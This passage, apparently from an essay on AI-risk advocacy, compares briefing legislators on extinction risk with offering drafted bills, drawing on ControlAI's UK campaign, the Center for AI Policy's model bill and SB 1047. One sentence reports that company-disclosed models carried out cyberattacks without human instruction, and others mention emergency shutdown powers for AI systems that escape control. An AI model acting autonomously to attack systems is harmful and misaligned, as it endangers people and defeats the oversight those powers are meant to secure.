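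The experiment gives some support to advocates who start with the problem, because a story about one man's wrongful arrest drew as much interest as a fact sheet. But Schiff and Schiff did not test whether requesting support for a particular policy helps or hurts, since the versions they describe asked legislators only to learn more. The study also took place about a year before ChatGPT was released. The stories were not about extinction, and opening a link about facial recognition does not show that a legislator believes advanced AI could kill everyone.

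Another researcher, Adam Zelizer, did experiment with briefings about actual bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how he met with about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, which let him compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those of colleagues who had not. His 2018 dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, argues that staff briefings help legislators take positions on proposals. This is encouraging for briefers with a bill, but every briefing concerned a bill already on the agenda, and no group heard about the underlying problem alone.

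### Three public statements

Advocates for awareness-raising also argue that more people agree on the risks of AI than on the solutions, as the commenter from CeSIA put it. Three public statements allow a rough test of this argument. It is only rough because the statements also differ in their dates, organisers and publicity.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not pause quickly. They also recommended new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Elon Musk signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no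 leading laboratory announced the pause.

The letter calling for a pause in AI development drew criticism for both its remedy and its account of the problem. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues objected that it focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected the harm AI companies were already causing. Leaving out the pause would not have answered their objection.

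Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was deliberately short, to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He thought a long list of possible interventions would dilute the message.

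Hendrycks was concerned about losing signatories and blurring the message. This differs from solution aversion because he did not claim that a proposal would make readers doubt the risk. His objection to a long list of proposals also leaves room for a single, clear request, although even one request can keep important people away, as it did with the March letter.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed this one too. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden. The company heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not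 sign this one.

Proposing a remedy therefore did narrow the coalition, but it split the companies that would bear the cost from people outside them. The Republicans and Democrats who signed in 2025 agreed on a much stronger measure than a six-month pause. This is good news for advocates with a proposal, who need votes from both parties but not necessarily the companies' support. It also fits poorly with the prediction that demanding government action will drive conservatives away, though conservatives who disliked the ban could have declined to sign.

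The two 2023 statements also show why "more people agree on the risks" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The sentence on extinction doesn't specify how AI might cause it, how likely it is or when it could happen. Someone worried about engineered pandemics could sign it alongside someone worried about systems that escape human control. Much of the agreement came from this vagueness, as it does with broad principles for regulation. A fair comparison would match a specific law with a specific account of the danger, which would probably get much less agreement than the one sentence did.

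CeSIA's commenter notes that most AI companies have already voluntarily committed to red lines at an international summit in Seoul, and thinks that advocacy groups are poorly coordinated and each push their own idea. Another participant, who had tried to coordinate American groups, replied that sharing information better would not make them adopt a common plan, because they have different funders, principles and interests. If this is right, waiting won't resolve the advocates' disagreements, and an office will continue to hear several proposals from people who share the same fear.

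### Fear and something to do

Withholding every suggestion also has a drawback, according to research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing harm that could happen to them. A 2015 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect, and the researchers identified no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

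Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could carry out the recommended action and that it would help, though they had some effect without this reassurance. They were also more effective when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a behaviour that people had to repeat. This suggests that a warning in a briefing would achieve more with a feasible action attached, though a briefing without an ask may still have some effect.

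Much of this research concerns health, where the person who feels afraid can usually act. Someone who reads about a disease can get the vaccine and be protected. A legislator who hears about extinction can't personally prevent it, and a briefer can't honestly promise that a licensing regime would. The briefer can make only smaller claims, such as that a minister will reply to a written question, or that writing to a committee chair takes an afternoon.

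These smaller actions also avoid much of the resistance that solution aversion predicts. A conservative legislator who dislikes regulation and a liberal who distrusts the security services can both ask what the government knows about frontier models without endorsing a new agency. The parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez's briefing wanted something practical to do, and García Martínez could have suggested such an action before either of them had decided what the law should say.

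## Building shared understanding first

From the start of its British campaign in September 2024, ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign its statement, and it proposed a prohibition on superintelligence only later. The campaign therefore shows what happens when advocates postpone a legislative proposal, not when they make no request at all. A group of American senators and an international panel of scientists came closer to teaching without requesting anything.

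### The bet on common knowledge

People have common knowledge of a danger when they know about it and also know that others know. An MP who worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but has less to fear after seeing fifty colleagues sign a statement. García Martínez expected the early work to be slow because each conversation would start from nothing, and expected later conversations to build on the support already won. This is why ControlAI wanted signatures, which it treated as a verifiable sign that parliamentarians understood the issue and wanted others to know it.

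The statement opens with a warning about extinction and closes with a call for binding regulation. In between, it contrasts specialised AI, which helps growth and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security," so MPs could sign it without opposing AI in general. It presents the regulation as a promise for the UK to keep. Labour had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy, and an opposition MP could sign to hold the government to its word.

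García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament. She first looked for members interested in AI but found this slow, so she wrote to parliamentarians more widely and kept following up. She briefed more than 70 between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Around 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for simple tasks.

García Martínez usually began with the list of people who had signed the 2023 statement, because she thought a policy adviser from a campaign group couldn't make a claim about extinction credible on her own. Some parliamentarians were surprised to find the heads of AI companies among the names. She then explained that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their abilities line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She also brought press articles and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted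 developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. She kept the arguments simple enough for parliamentarians to repeat, since they would be reluctant to sign something they couldn't explain to constituents.

Most of the objections she heard were about whether AI posed a serious risk. Some parliamentarians thought technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too risky, and a staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A proposal for licences or audits wouldn't have answered any of these objections. This is probably the best practical argument for explaining the problem first, because officials who trust a company's board to prevent a disaster have no reason to want a regulator.

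When García Martínez made a clear request, one in three lawmakers she met in this phase agreed to support the statement. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and the number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less work. By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

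### From a statement to a shutdown power

As support grew, ControlAI's conversations with parliamentarians turned to prohibition, and some parliamentarians began calling for it in public. MPs did so in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement against it.

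Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records another Lords debate three weeks later, in which a speaker cited the committee under Mary Warnock that studied in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, before they could keep embryos alive that long, and Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. The speaker wanted Britain to give a similar lead on superintelligence before anyone builds it. The example supports specific proposals as well as awareness-raising, because the committee spent two years building an understanding of the subject and also gave Parliament a precise number.

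On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs who support ControlAI, led by Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill, then going through Parliament, would update the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services. Sobel had drafted the amendment, new clause 12, with ControlAI's input. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it and that the government had not endorsed it.

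New clause 12, as printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. It would not have banned superintelligence. To use this power, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

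The clause would also have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have had seven days to report the reasons to Parliament, and in some cases operators could have gone to the High Court. Even without an emergency, the Secretary of State would have had to report every six months on possible causes of one, including the development of "superintelligent AI". This duty was a form of awareness-raising, since it would have regularly brought the subject back to Parliament.

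On 16 June 2026, the Commons debated new clause 12, the proposal that had come out of 18 months of briefings, alongside about twenty others on matters from retail businesses to election security. MPs voted on only three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the clause was not among them. They rejected all three and then passed the bill without a vote on it as a whole.

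The idea soon returned in the House of Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the same bill, and the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still calling for emergency powers in early September.

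The government then proposed its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause from the same period that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

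ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to this, because its supporters had argued for AI powers in this bill seven months earlier. But the government had other reasons to act, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents showing that their models could carry out attacks without human instruction. The government's powers also differ from those in new clause 12, because ministers could inspect and test without necessarily being able to order a shutdown.

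Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence, introduced on 8 September, was the clearest result of ControlAI's later requests. Stan writes that the signatories of the letter supporting it included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and gives 13 November as the date of the bill's second reading. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill but left room for narrower measures against national security risks.

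### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the group says its work led to parliamentary hearings. According to ControlAI's founder, posting as Andrea (2026), the witnesses included two people from ControlAI, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. All three organisations campaign on the dangers of superintelligence. The hearings show that ControlAI's allies could reach a committee, but they are weak evidence of whether its members were convinced. ControlAI has since begun a Canadian campaign for a prohibition, but the group's account mentions no Canadian bill.

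ControlAI tells American offices about the prohibition from the start. With the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. It says that it does not support measures that fail to address the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. It has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials about legislation against superintelligence.

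In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department is ready to regulate it. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nothing published so far links the bills to ControlAI's briefings. Sanders and Casar could easily have taken up the issue without them, and the pause they propose goes beyond ControlAI's request.

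### What the British figures can support

ControlAI supplies almost all the evidence on its campaign. The most detailed assessment appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about how to do the most good, and it isn't independent either. Its two writers, one of whom is lgonza, both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism. They took their figures on ControlAI from its impact report, its website and its staff.

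The writers count 125 parliamentarians who had signed the statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The writers compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it is among the fastest and most efficient they found. They count 16 months of outreach, starting in December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would extend the outreach to 20 months and reduce the rate of recruitment by a fifth.

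The type of legislator affects the comparison even more. Three of the eight campaigns asked MPs to back a specific proposal, as ControlAI asked them to back its statement. Dividing lgonza's totals by each campaign's length gives a rate for MPs alone.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Length | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on extinction risk and binding regulation | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
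| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | A parliamentary motion for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as quickly as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The comparison is partly unfair to ControlAI, because the other campaigns took up causes that most MPs already knew. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI also had about three staff working with parliamentarians, while the Big Ask had 10 to 20 and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Recruiting 46 MPs to an unfamiliar cause with about three staff is an achievement, but the evidence doesn't show that the method is faster than others.

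The Big Ask is also the only campaign in the table that sought and won a specific law. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to demand binding cuts in emissions, the government announced a bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. Most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem, which suggests that a demand for a particular law can succeed quickly once legislators share an understanding of the danger. ControlAI is trying to create that understanding and then use it, and has made much more progress on creating it than on using it.

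Conversion rates are harder to interpret. ControlAI's rate rose from about one in three in the first phase to 48.5% by May 2026, counting only politicians who weren't already supporters when they met the group. Better explanations might account for the rise, but so might the growing list of signatories, because it is easier to sign a statement that 80 colleagues have already signed. ControlAI wanted the list to have this effect, but it also makes the later signatures weaker evidence of what each person understood.

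Some parliamentarians signed without a full briefing. The writers report more than 160 meetings. Even if 160 meetings had each been with a new politician who didn't yet support the campaign, a 48.5% signing rate would yield about 78 signatures. That leaves around 47 people who signed by email, before a meeting had properly begun or in some other way. The writers attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The rest could mean that awareness was spreading between colleagues, as García Martínez hoped, or that some people signed a reasonable-sounding statement after very little discussion.

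ControlAI also doesn't know how the parliamentarians it briefed differ from those who ignored its emails. Many of those who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably already worried. The peer who called for an international prohibition on 8 January had been interested in AI since reading the book *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken about it in the Lords while in their twenties, decades before ControlAI existed. If the peer had a briefing, it may have influenced when they gave the speech more than what they believed.

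No one knows how many parliamentarians would have taken up the issue without the briefings. García Martínez names two other causes of their interest, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI could separate its own effect from these by inviting a random half of the remaining parliamentarians first, then comparing what the two halves said in debates and written questions over the next few months. The comparison would be imperfect because briefed members talk to their colleagues, but it would take little extra work, since the group already contacts parliamentarians without introduction.

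A signature is also a small commitment, though lgonza classes ControlAI's request as a high one because signatories back a specific position under their own names. The first few supporters probably did risk their reputations. Support shrank as later requests became more specific. By May, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement. More than 70 signed the September letter asking the prime minister to support a ban, and 11 MPs backed the shutdown amendment. These groups overlap only in part, and peers can't sponsor Commons amendments, so it is fairer to compare the amendment's 11 supporters with the 46 or so MPs who had signed the statement.

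Supporters may also leave office. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, built a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs over 15 years but had 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales were due to elect new legislatures two days after lgonza counted ControlAI's supporters, so some of the 32 in the devolved legislatures may have lost their seats almost at once. Advocates who build understanding but don't turn it into law have to rebuild some of it after every election.

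ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, but British ministers control most of what becomes law. According to lgonza, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This difference in access helps explain why the government refused ControlAI's bill even though the group had gathered more than a hundred parliamentary supporters.

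### Teaching without asking

The largest attempt to educate American legislators about AI was not tied to a particular bill. In 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised nine AI Insight Forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer thought that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, on 13 September, and heard from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other executives, as well as union leaders and civil rights advocates. Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections and copyright, and one in December covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios."

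The forums were closed to the press. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected that powerful companies were advising Congress in private. Schumer told reporters that everyone in the first session raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. That answer, like the principles that attract broad support elsewhere, left open what the role should be.

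The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for Senate committees, after nine forums with more than 150 participants. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and listed dozens of subjects for committees to consider. On dangerous models, they agreed that committees should develop a framework for deciding when the law should require testing before release, but they did not answer that question themselves.

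Congress passed no law on frontier models before its session ended in January 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill in July 2024 to give the government's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, but it never became law. Young and his colleagues had introduced that bill before the roadmap appeared. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had mentioned this problem, but senators had pursued it through a separate bill, and the victims could describe the harm themselves.

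Green-Lowe could reasonably cite the forums as a warning against teaching senators without making a specific request, since the senators learned a great deal and then left the hard choices to committees. But many of the participants' written statements included recommendations. The Senate didn't agree on which to adopt, and a presidential election was approaching, so a well-drafted bill from outside might have stalled too.

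The teaching also may not have reached far. The American advocate quoted by García Martínez met at least five congressional offices in December 2024, some on the Judiciary Committee, that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model works. These offices may not have taken part in the Senate's forums, and a session for 60 senators doesn't brief the staff of the other 475 members of Congress.

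The International AI Safety Report goes further in separating evidence from advice. Its mandate is to summarise the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers might reduce them, without recommending policy. Governments agreed to the project at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate an advisory panel. The experts published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

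Leaving out policy recommendations makes it easier for countries to take part. China, the United States and the European Union disagree about how to regulate AI, and each would have had reason to stay away from a report that recommended licences or a ban. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar rule for similar reasons. The report's neutrality also protects it from the kind of reaction that Campbell and Kay found, because readers who dislike regulation can't reject the evidence over a policy recommendation attached to it.

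No law has followed directly from the report, and its contributors weren't trying to produce one. Its influence has come through people who were asking for action. García Martínez uses it in briefings to show that the loss of human control is a recognised scientific concern. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited it at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when he said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs." Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, a law adopted before the first full report came out.

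Kyle, a minister in a government that had promised binding regulation, gave a warning as strong as anything in ControlAI's statement. A year later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), the government told the House of Lords that it would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation.

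## Offering officials drafted legislation

ControlAI briefed British parliamentarians for two years before one of them introduced the bill it had drafted. In Washington, CAIP worked in roughly the opposite order, publishing a complete bill in April 2024 and then trying to persuade congressional offices to use it. Drafted text can save a busy office weeks of work, but it doesn't help an office that isn't worried about the problem.

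### From a group's draft to a bill

Anyone can write a bill, but it needs a legislator to introduce it. In the US Congress, a staffer who likes an outside draft discusses it with the member, changes whatever the member dislikes and sends it to the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel. The non-partisan lawyers there put it into legislative language and fit it into existing law. After the member introduces the bill, the committee that receives it can rewrite it, and both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it.

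Few outside drafts could get through this process unchanged, and their writers don't always expect them to. The Center for AI Policy invited offices to use "part or all" of its *Model Legislation* (2024) and offered to help adapt it. An office might take only a definition of a frontier model, or ignore the text and ask the group to comment on a bill the office is already writing.

Legislators also publish drafts. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and opened a public inbox for comments before introducing it, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance unless Congress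 changed it. Groups that respond to such a draft can request a precise change without first convincing the sponsors that AI needs a law.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Researchers have observed since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. This pattern doesn't fit the common assumption among political scientists that lobbyists either trade favours for votes or change legislators' minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain it by treating lobbying as a gift of labour. The lobbyist gives a sympathetic office policy analysis, draft text, speeches and news about what other offices intend, and the office gets more done on a goal it already had.

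Hall and Deardorff's model starts from the fact that legislators have to work to influence policy and never have enough time. Each office divides a limited budget of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else it cares about. In the model, lobbying enlarges this budget and leaves the office's goals unchanged, whereas most theories of lobbying are about changing those goals.

Hall and Deardorff distinguish two forms of help from lobbyists. With a simple grant, the office receives finished work, such as a speech that the member was going to give anyway, and spends much of the time it saves on other issues. With a matching grant, the help grows with the effort that the office itself puts in. They think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, because a lobbyist's idea for an amendment achieves nothing until a staffer develops it and finds colleagues to support it.

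The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Each office has 100 hours of staff time a month and always devotes the same share of its total effort to AI. The simple grant is four hours of finished work on AI. Under the matching grant, the group adds an hour of work for each hour the office spends on AI.

| Share of effort the office gives AI | Hours of work on AI with no help | With a simple grant | With a matching grant |
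|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 52 | 100 |

The office in the second row accepts four hours of help on AI but does only 12 minutes more work on it than before, because it spends the rest of the saved time on other issues. Matching works much better, and best for the office that cares most about AI. If matching also made AI seem a better use of time, the office might shift hours from its other issues. The office that gives AI no time gains nothing from either kind of help.

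Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially productive ones such as committee leaders. They also predict that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators, and that their help won't make those legislators more active when they do. If they are right, an office that isn't already persuaded is unlikely to introduce a model bill that a briefer gives it.

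They do allow for persuasion, but only when a legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. These conditions rarely occur together in Congress, where much of the work on a bill takes place in committee or in private. They also argue that a campaign to make constituents care about an issue, such as one that teaches parents how air pollution affects children with asthma, would make an ally work harder, make an opponent less active and perhaps change the vote of someone in the middle. Public awareness of AI risk could work in the same way.

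Hall and Deardorff's theory fits some of the field experiments on lobbying. Camp and colleagues found that lobbyists' expertise didn't change legislators' public positions, but under the theory a subsidy would change how hard legislators work, which the experiment's two measures of position might miss. The extra bills in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration are a sign of such effort. However, Hall and Deardorff built their theory to explain patterns that other researchers had already found, so those patterns can't independently test it.

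A request for help can also be strategic. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2019) models a policymaker and a lobby, both with limited resources, and finds that the policymaker sometimes induces the lobby to provide the subsidy. When staffers asked Wasil for draft text, some may have wanted him to do the work of developing a policy, whatever they thought of the risk. Hall and Miler apply the theory to oversight, where lobbyists help legislators who want to challenge a government agency. For an AI briefer, this could mean drafting a letter asking an agency how it monitors frontier models.

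Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that the lobbyist already has allies. When Wasil toured Congress in 2023, he found roughly four well-placed staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk. By that theory, a finished bill would have been useful to those staffers and nearly useless to everyone else he met. Advocates of awareness-raising could reasonably reply that their work produces more such staffers.

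### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Its representatives met more than 50 congressional staffers while it was still drafting legislation, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. CAIP announced the resulting model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

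The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of the more worrying systems would have needed separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, hold its weights (the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it) and release it. The bill also included criminal penalties, protection for whistleblowers and emergency powers.

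A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version that was built around private audits and exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Green-Lowe writes that the group wanted a more Republican-friendly scheme that relied less on bureaucracy.

CAIP averaged about six full-time staff, and by May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about 18 a month. Three offices accepted its edits to their own AI bills. Green-Lowe says the edits were changes such as stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. None of the three bills passed, which he plausibly attributes to an unusually unproductive Congress, so there is no way to tell whether the edits would have mattered. Outsiders also can't check the edits, because he doesn't name the offices, saying that would seriously breach Washington's norms.

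CAIP's own bill was less successful than its edits. It had no congressional sponsor in 2024, and Green-Lowe mentions none in his account of the group's achievements up to May 2025. In the same month as CAIP's first draft, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a two-page framework on extreme AI risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, quotes one of the senators calling it a starting point for discussion. By December they had developed it into a bill. Green-Lowe objects that the bill covers only misuse related to weapons of mass destruction, not systems that escape control. Offices may prefer a short outline that they can develop themselves to a complete text from outside.

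Offices were more receptive to smaller contributions. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Several offices invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15 proposals.

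Green-Lowe reports that one of the most common questions staffers asked in his meetings was how a particular group viewed CAIP's policy, because most offices prefer to support bills that can pass. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of information political intelligence. A briefer needs contacts to provide it, however well drafted the bill is.

Green-Lowe's experience also affected how far the bill went. When CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. Discussing mandatory security audits led to further meetings with more senior staff. ControlAI, which proposes a prohibition from the start, has since found some willing listeners in American offices. Audiences may have changed after 2025, or the two groups may judge a successful meeting differently.

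CAIP ran out of money before its revised bill could make much progress. It needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten and had about $150,000 left in May 2025. Green-Lowe lists eight funders that had turned it down. Some told him that other projects looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, but none gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the group closed within weeks for lack of funding. A former employee later acknowledged that the group had hired too quickly and that disagreements about its direction had led two founding members to leave early.

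The closure shows a practical weakness of the approach, because a bill needs people to explain and revise it for years and CAIP lasted about two. The drafts remain available, but an office that wants to adapt them can no longer consult the group that wrote them. The closure is little evidence of whether a model bill can succeed in Congress.

### What the text made CAIP decide

Drafting legislation forced the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) to settle questions that a statement of principle can leave open. Staffers often asked which Cabinet department should run the proposed office. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that already worked on AI standards, but CAIP learned from NIST employees that the institute did not want to enforce rules. In *US Senate Gets Ready to Pile More AI Responsibilities on NIST*, CAIP criticised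 senators for proposing to expand NIST's role, arguing that NIST was committed to voluntary standards. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Romney's bill later proposed as well.

A group that campaigns for "stronger oversight of AI" might never discover this problem. CAIP could answer the staffers only because it had studied how several departments were organised and asked the people who would have to do the work.

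Precise text also let sympathetic readers point out specific problems. The blogger Zvi (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the first bill section by section and supported much of it, including compulsory insurance. He thought the threshold for monthly testing, 10^24 FLOP, was too low. He noticed that the bill called for application fees without giving amounts, and didn't make clear which new features would require another training permit. He was also puzzled that it asked developers for benchmark scores before training had begun.

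Zvi's main worry was the agency's discretion. Officials would score permit applications on factors including the applicant's reputation, so a company could follow every written rule and still be refused. He could imagine a government using this power to deny Elon Musk a permit or to keep out newcomers. But he also thought that companies would find ways around purely technical rules, and that any rules strict enough to prevent this would burden everyone more. CAIP gave officials some of this flexibility so that they could update the rules as AI changed. Advocates who call only for "a licensing regime" can avoid this trade-off between flexibility and the risk of abuse.

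The drafted legislation also gave critics more to attack. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would require advance permission for something the Constitution protects. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson argued that the bill would let a single administrator halt the whole frontier AI industry for six months, and would let the government seize hardware and use guards to remove people from facilities. He called the bill the product of a radical faction within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money it gives.

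In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe replied that emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, and denied that the bill covered benign systems such as weather forecasting. By Zvi's reading, weather forecasting is among the uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, so some developers might still have had to file one.

Chilson also said that open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, would have to identify all their users. Green-Lowe called this false, but he argued only that such projects would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point shows that they could skip the identity checks. Publishing the bill let readers compare each claim with its text, but it also meant that CAIP's director had to spend his letter defending emergency powers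 instead of explaining why AI might be dangerous.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing an AI safety bill with outside backing. In California, outside groups that help develop a bill and campaign for it are called its sponsors. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; the advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

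Wiener was already an ally. According to Zvi's *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, he had published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, and said he would cheer if Congress passed a strong law but was not holding his breath. The sponsors could give him expertise and campaigners without first persuading him that the problem was serious, though they may have influenced him before the outline appeared.

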